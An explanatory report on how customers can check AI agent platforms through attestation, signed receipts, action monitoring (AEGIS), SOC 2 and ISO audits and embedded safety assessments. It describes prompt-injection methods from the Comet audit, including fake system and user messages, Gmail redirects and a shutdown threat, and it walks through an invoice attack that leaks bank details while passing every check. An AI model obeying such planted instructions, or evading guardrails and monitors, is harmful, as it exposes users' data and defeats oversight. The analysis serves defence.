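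Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In separate tests, they altered the guardrail's code, the report and the answer, and the checks caught every change. Running in the TEE made guardrail checks and answers 25–38% slower. Creating a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one that could run the agent, but still only about 19 cents an hour.

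The guardrails made many mistakes, and an unsafe answer that a guardrail misses still comes with a valid proof. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Loki, a fact checker, caught 81% of the false statements, and 29% of its alarms were false.

For this reason Jin and colleagues warn against presenting a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also bypass the guardrail. They suggest letting developers supply only text prompts, not code.

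Another gap comes from outside services. In the experiments, the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran on other companies' servers, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter. The proof shows that the wrapper requested a verdict, but the user still has to trust whoever returned it. The design also isn't meant to hide messages from the developer.

For the invoice agent, such a proof would be useful if the guardrail checked for invoices going to unknown recipients, but a guardrail that checked only for abusive language would produce an equally valid proof. Jin and colleagues have released their code and a working demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, but this is a workshop paper and the method is still experimental.

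### Receipts for answers and actions

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard record for a single use of a model. Software in a TEE signs a receipt containing hashes of the model's files, the request, the answer and the machine's attestation report. A customer who kept the request and the answer can later show that they match the receipt. In the first version of the draft, Tsyrulnikov estimated that the cryptography takes only about 37 millionths of a second.

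If the software that signs a receipt is malicious, it can sign hashes of a request and an answer that the model never handled. The attestation report usually dates from when the software started, so it doesn't show when the model ran. The receipt covers the CPU's TEE but not the GPU's. Hashes don't always keep the text secret, because anyone who has the receipt for a yes-or-no answer can hash both options and see which matches.

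An agent that calls its model 20 times would produce 20 receipts, with no record of the tool calls in between. The receipts include sequence numbers, but a complete sequence doesn't prove that the operator handed over every receipt. Tsyrulnikov's company has tested the format on three cloud platforms. The IETF lists the draft as work in progress, and the July version expires in January 2027.

Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes receipts for the actions themselves. Each receipt contains a hash of the one before it, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain. Removing the last few leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, but a customer who saved the latest hash after each task could detect the removal. This too is one person's draft, from August 2026, and has no formal standing at the IETF.

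### Attesting observed actions with AEGIS

Receipts record an agent's actions but don't show whether the agent should have taken them. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that tries to detect actions that don't belong to the agent's task. It is designed for research computing centres, where many users share machines and files. The main threat is an authorised agent that follows planted instructions and sends data out through the encrypted connection to its own model. Identity checks don't catch this because the agent has valid credentials.

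AEGIS starts with a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes that the task needs. A probe in each machine's kernel watches the agent's system calls. Every second, the probe contributes to a signed bundle of evidence, which a central verifier compares with the profile. AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut it off from shared files, pause it or terminate it, depending on how serious the violation is. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because one agent may leave data in a shared folder for another to send.

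In tests on one machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three attempts, typically after half a second. By then, the attacks had stolen 50 to 519 bytes. In a parallel set of tests, they stole 50 to 521 bytes in total, so almost all the data had gone before the alarm. Half a second is fast enough to stop someone copying an entire mailbox, but a mail token could easily fit into 519 bytes.

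AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions. By the formula used earlier for clean test runs, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, or higher if the actions were not independent.

The paper's title is an overstatement, as its limitations section shows. AEGIS does not count an action as a violation if the profile wrongly permits it. If the invoice agent may read the invoices and send text to its model, AEGIS reports no violation when the agent does both. Li, Niu and colleagues also assume that the kernel, the probe and the control software are trustworthy. On a hosted platform all three belong to the operator, so the signed evidence would help the operator catch a hijacked agent but would not protect a customer from the operator.

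Running the monitoring inside a TEE could give customers their own evidence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying each entry in an agent's log to attested software, but lists this as an open gap that would be difficult engineering to close. AEGIS is a working prototype that has been tested on a small scale, and it is further from use on commercial agent platforms than private inference is.

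### A leak in which every check passes

The strongest objection to relying on attestation is that correct, attested code can follow a planted instruction and send data through a permitted channel. The invoice task tests this claim under conditions that favour attestation.

Suppose the agent runs on a finished version of Omega. The hardware is sound, outsiders have rebuilt all the software, and the customer's own client checks every attestation report. The policy lets the agent read the mailbox and save one report in a folder that the company shares with an outside bookkeeper. The bookkeeper emails an invoice with a hidden instruction to add every supplier's bank details to that report. The model follows the instruction, and the bookkeeper opens the folder and reads the details. Every measurement matches, the policy permits the file, and the log records the action correctly.

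The evidence suggests that an agent could pass attestation and still be attacked successfully. In Omega's tests without a policy, about 98% of attacks succeeded against an unmodified model, whose measurement would have matched the expected value every time. The Cowork leak showed that a real product can send files out through an approved address. Neither case involved a fully attested agent, but attestation would not have changed what the model read or where the rules let it send data.

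The claim doesn't hold for every agent, though. If only the customer can open the folder and the agent has no other way to send data, a planted instruction can make the agent falsify the totals but can't get the bank details to the attacker. Attestation helps here by giving the customer evidence that the operator enforced those limits.

How much a permitted channel can leak also depends on how many different messages the agent can send. Suppose the agent may ask a website for the exchange rate of one of 32 currencies. Ignoring timing, each request can carry at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits to someone who can see the website's traffic. A 16-digit account number contains about 53 bits, so leaking it would take 11 requests. A limit of two requests would keep most of it secret. The bookkeeper's attack succeeds because a report is free text, so one file can hold the whole list.

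### Controls and records that would narrow the gap

| Addition | What it would do for the invoice agent | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Attest the loop, connector proxy, sandbox and storage | Stop the operator's staff from reading the emails between turns | Outside services and planted instructions |
| Enforce rules on recipients, folders and accounts outside the model | Block files sent to strangers, including through an attacker's account on an approved service | Data hidden in permitted text |
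| Let a separate agent read the emails and pass on only supplier, date and amount | Keep hidden instructions away from the agent that writes and files the report | False amounts |
| Show the user the finished report before filing it | Give the user a chance to spot the bank details | Users who approve without reading |
| Monitor actions while the agent runs | Cut short a large leak | Small secrets, which leave in the first second |
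| Keep chained receipts and give the customer the latest hash | Reveal altered or missing records | False entries by dishonest signing software |

The separate reader would be the most effective defense in the bookkeeper example. The fields must have strict formats, because a free-text "supplier" field could also carry an instruction. Software outside the model should enforce the formats, and attestation could show the customer that it does.

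Records are most useful if they link each action to the request that justified it. Otsuka and colleagues find that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, doesn't provide this link. An investigator may therefore see that the agent saved a file but not which instruction or approval led to it. Toraman distinguishes between a person approving an action beforehand, another system reporting success and the intended effect occurring, each of which requires its own evidence. For the invoice agent, the customer can compare the operator's receipts with the mail provider's and shared folder's access logs, which the operator doesn't control.

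## Reading audits, certificates and bug bounty programmes

A customer who deletes a session can't tell whether the operator has erased the files or only hidden them. Attestation identifies the software that is running, but it doesn't show what happens to old backups. An auditor can ask for the backup schedule and the deletion logs, and interview the employees responsible. Operators pay outsiders for several kinds of examination and show customers some of the results.

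### Who examines what, and who pays

| Document | Who does the work | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I report | A licensed accounting firm | An opinion on whether controls were suitably designed on one date |
| SOC 2 Type II report | A licensed accounting firm | An opinion on whether controls also worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months, with the tests and their results |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | Confirmation that the company manages information security in the way the standard requires |
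| ISO 42001 certificate | A certification body | The same for managing AI, such as assigning responsibility and assessing effects on people |
| Penetration test report | A security firm | Weaknesses found by people imitating attackers, usually over days or weeks |
| Source code review | A security firm | Weaknesses found by reading the program |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who takes part | Usually no report, only a payment for each valid flaw |

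A control is any measure meant to reduce a risk, such as requiring a second engineer to approve a change. The operator pays for everything in the table. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, so payment alone doesn't discredit the result. But the operator also largely decides what the examiners may look at, so customers should find out the scope before they read the conclusion.

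SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification. An accountant examines a company's controls and gives an opinion with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The examination can cover any of five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Two companies with the same "SOC 2 certified" badge may therefore have been examined on different categories.

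An ISO 27001 certificate is usually a page or two long. Control Institute's *Audit Criteria* explains that auditors check the company against the standard's general requirements and against security controls listed in an annex. The company lists the controls it has selected in a document called the Statement of Applicability. A customer should ask for that document and read the certificate's scope, which may name only one product. An ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has a process for judging the risks of its AI, but not that anyone tried to break out of the sandbox.

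A bug bounty is most useful to customers if its rules invite researchers to look for ways to escape the sandbox or reach other tenants' data, because researchers then have permission and a reason to try. But if an operator publishes nothing about the reports it receives, customers can't tell a secure product from one that nobody tested. Some programmes also forbid researchers to publish their findings.

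### A reading order for a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 reports are long, and operators normally share them only under a confidentiality agreement. The following order shows early on whether the report covers the part a customer cares about:

1. **System description.** The operator writes this part and the auditor checks it. It should name the product and every component that handles customers' data. The opinion doesn't extend to anything outside this boundary.
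2. **Period.** The opinion covers only the stated dates, as Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* points out. Operators sometimes cover the months since then with a "bridge letter", which is their own statement and not the auditor's.
3. **Criteria.** According to KSM's *What's new with SOC 2 updated AICPA guidance*, the audited company in theory chooses which categories the report covers. The criteria for disposing of customers' data belong mainly to confidentiality and privacy, so a report on security alone may not cover deletion.
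4. **Excluded suppliers.** Under the "carve-out" method, the report identifies what a supplier does but leaves out the supplier's own controls. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor examines those too.
5. **Controls left to the customer.** The operator's controls may work only if customers do their part, for instance by removing the accounts of former employees.
6. **Exceptions.** These are cases in which a control failed the auditor's test. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if the failures were not serious enough, so customers should read the individual results.

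### A clean report that leaves out the sandbox

Suppose the operator of the invoice agent has a Type II report for January to June 2026, with a clean opinion and no exceptions. The report covers only the security category. The system description covers the website, the control plane and the customer database, and lists the supplier that runs agent-written code as carved out. Customers are responsible for limiting the agent's access to their mailboxes.

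The operator can truthfully advertise a clean SOC 2 Type II report even though the auditor never examined the sandbox that opens the PDFs. The auditor may have checked that the operator reviews its supplier every year, but that shows only that the review took place. The customer needs the supplier's own report, which should include the isolation boundary in its system description and cover a period that overlaps with the operator's report. If the supplier rents its machines from a cloud provider and carves that provider out too, the customer also needs the cloud provider's report.

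Auditors also rely on samples for the parts they do test. Suppose the operator made 400 changes to staff access rights in those six months, and eight of them lacked approval. If the auditor picks 25 changes at random, the chance of missing all eight is:

(375/400) × (374/399) × … × (368/393) ≈ 0.59

The auditor would therefore find no exceptions about 59% of the time. A clean result is good evidence that approval was normal practice, but weak evidence that nobody gave a colleague improper access to customers' mailboxes.

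### Criteria for AI agents

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, partly because of AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new "points of focus" in the draft, including prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and training data management. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier.

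The revision will not guarantee that an auditor looks at prompt injection. Points of focus help to judge whether a company meets a criterion, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls need not address every one. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA also wants to update the rules for describing the system, and this second consultation may matter more to someone looking for the sandbox in a SOC 2 report.

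In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint assurance offering for AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI agents. Those risks go beyond failures to separate one tenant from another, so customers should read these reports in the same order as any other.

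### Allegations of reports without testing

A SOC 2 report is worth little if the auditor did not do the tests. US state law reserves these examinations for licensed accountants, who must be independent of the company they examine. But many companies now prepare for audits with software from vendors that also introduce them to auditors. Pawlicki describes allegations that some vendors promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports, which accountants then sign without doing any work. Pawlicki names no vendor and stresses that most companies hire credible auditors.

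The most detailed public allegations concern Delve, a US start-up that sells compliance software. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accuses the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and producing identical reports for its customers, who include several AI start-ups. DeepDelver is anonymous and claims to work for a former or current customer. The article describes ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public security page that was complete before the customer had done any work and listed a penetration test the customer never had. DeepDelver published a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports as evidence.

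IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that auditors' conclusions allegedly existed before the observation periods ended. Controls allegedly passed without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests. IANS Research warns that, if this is accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it is an automation platform and doesn't issue reports. It says licensed auditors test the controls independently and customers may choose their own auditor. It attributes the similar wording to shared standards, and says the pre-filled documents are templates that customers are responsible for correcting.

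The similarity of the reports can't settle the dispute, because an honest auditor and a dishonest one could both start from the same template. Records of what the auditors tested would be much better evidence. Delve says its customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. This may be innocent, since the audited company is supposed to write the system description, but it would not be innocent if the draft already contained test results.

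The AICPA has responded to the wider problem through peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026 that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may compare about five engagements led by different partners, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Engagements that ignore the client's particular risks do not conform to professional standards.

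Customers can do a rough version of this check. They can confirm that the auditor is licensed and takes part in peer review, that the opinion is dated after the end of the audit period, and that the tests mention the operator's actual systems. If they have another company's report from the same auditor, identical test results in both would be a reason to ask questions.

### The Comet audit

Security firms' reports have no standard form, so customers have to work out what a test covered from whatever the firm or the operator publishes. Trail of Bits audited Perplexity's Comet browser in April 2025, before the browser launched, and published an account in February 2026.

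The testers began with a threat model, using their own process, TRAIL. They divided Comet into two zones: the user's computer, which holds cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hold chats and agent sessions. They traced how the AI assistant's tools carry data between the zones. The assistant could fetch web pages, control the browser and search its history, so an attacker whose web page influenced the assistant could use those tools to steal data.

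The Trail of Bits team used four techniques, often in combination:

- **Summarisation instructions.** A page told the assistant to collect three "fragments" in order to summarise it. The first address redirected to Gmail, so the user's emails became a fragment. Combining the fragments sent the emails to the testers' server.
- **Fake security mechanisms.** A page claimed to need a check for abuse, which required the assistant to copy text from another page. That page also redirected to Gmail.
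- **Fake system instructions.** Text on the page imitated a message from the people who run the assistant, such as a new policy requiring it to "validate" content.
- **Fake user requests.** Text on the page imitated a message from the user and authorised the assistant to share personal information with the testers' site.

All five published exploits began when a user asked the assistant to summarise a page the attacker controlled. One used a fake system message that threatened the assistant with shutdown and contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. A single failed attack is therefore poor evidence that a defence works, because slightly different wording may succeed.

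The published account explains the method and the exploits well, and gives five general recommendations, such as granting agents only the permissions they need. But it contains no full list of findings with their severity, no success rates and no results from retesting the repairs. Trail of Bits refers readers to Perplexity for the company's response, and quotes Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, who credits the audit with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch".

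Similar gaps were still open after the launch. In August 2025 the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet passed text from web pages to its model without separating it from the user's instructions (Willison, 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*). The team hid a command in a Reddit post that could take over the Perplexity account of anyone who asked Comet to summarise the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*.

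Brave's attack may have used a different flaw from those Trail of Bits found, but outsiders can't tell without published retests. The attack still shows that a pre-launch audit and a statement that the gaps are closed were not enough to establish that Comet resisted prompt injection.

### Two reviews of private inference

Trail of Bits published much more about Meta's Private Processing, the WhatsApp service described earlier. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records 12 weeks of effort and 28 issues: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Six consultants analysed the design, tested the infrastructure and reviewed the code, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*. The full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), includes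 a threat model with the attackers and attack scenarios the reviewers considered.

Several findings concerned users' anonymity rather than the TEE. Two medium-severity findings were that replacing encryption keys could reveal a user's identity. If an operator gives one user a key that nobody else has, every request encrypted with it identifies that user, even if a relay hides the user's address. An attestation report wouldn't reveal this, because the software inside the TEE could be exactly as expected.

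In a fix review, the testers check the repairs. It is the part of an audit that customers most need and operators most often leave out. It also guards against overstated summaries. CyberInsider reports that Meta addressed all the issues before release, but the fix review shows that Meta left eight minor ones unfixed, so "addressed" can include a decision not to fix something.

Hess and colleagues completed their report on 26 August 2025, but it did not become public until 7 April 2026, and the software may have changed a great deal in those seven months.

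Google has published less about its review. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Google engaged the firm from the spring of 2025 to examine Private AI Compute, first its architecture and then selected components. The report notes limits in how thoroughly the team could cover some of those components, including attestation and encryption on the way to the model server, the relay that hides users' addresses, and the transparency log. NCC Group still considers its coverage reasonable overall.

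In its summary, Google says an outside auditor confirmed that the design meets "strict privacy and security guidelines". That sentence doesn't mention that the audit's coverage had limits, which affected some of the components the privacy claim depends on. Google describes the review as a first step and plans to let outsiders verify more later.

### What auditors and attestation can each establish

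Auditors can examine people and procedures that no measurement covers. They can compare the list of administrators with employment records, check whether former employees lost their access, and trace a deletion request through to backups. They can also find out whether the company has rehearsed its response to a break-in, which matters because the three inference providers in Dragos's canary campaign didn't know that attackers were stealing prompts.

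Reviewers can also find design flaws that attestation would hide, such as the settings that Meta's server read after the measurement.

Attestation is better than an audit at establishing what is running now. A SOC 2 report for January to June can't show which program opened an invoice in December. With attestation, the customer's own client can check which program will receive the invoice before sending it. The client can repeat the check for every new connection, whereas an auditor samples a few past events. The check also doesn't depend on the operator's choice of auditor.

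Audits and attestation also cover gaps in each other. Attestation shows the invoice agent's customer that the VM has the measurement 484, but not who in the company could approve a different measurement and give the mail token to a VM that has it. An auditor can examine that approval process. If an auditor approves the release with the measurement 484, the customer can use attestation to refuse any other release.

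### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four AI safety organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company for a time. They will assess safeguards, monitoring systems and the alignment of OpenAI's models, meaning whether the models pursue the goals people intend.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models. They can read the models' unedited reasoning but must ask OpenAI for any further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff. It may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about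 models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will likewise report which access requests OpenAI refused. Customers would benefit if ordinary security audits also disclosed the limits of the work and any access requests that were refused.

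Critics argue that the access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but considers Altman's pledge unmet.

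For someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox, what these assessments cover matters more than how much access the assessors get. None of the published plans includes testing whether one ChatGPT customer can reach another's files, or whether OpenAI's administrators can read them. Even if an assessment found the models perfectly aligned, a bug in a shared cache could still show one customer's invoices to another.

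Wider access would not necessarily change this. GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors examine model alignment, how developers monitor the agents they use internally, and what those agents are permitted to do. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These recommendations concern the risks of AI inside the company that builds it, not the isolation of that company's customers from one another.

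### The auditors promised by the end of 2026

Outside auditors are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and finds the claim plausible.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Customers therefore can't yet assume that these auditors will examine tenant separation or staff access, or that their findings will be public.
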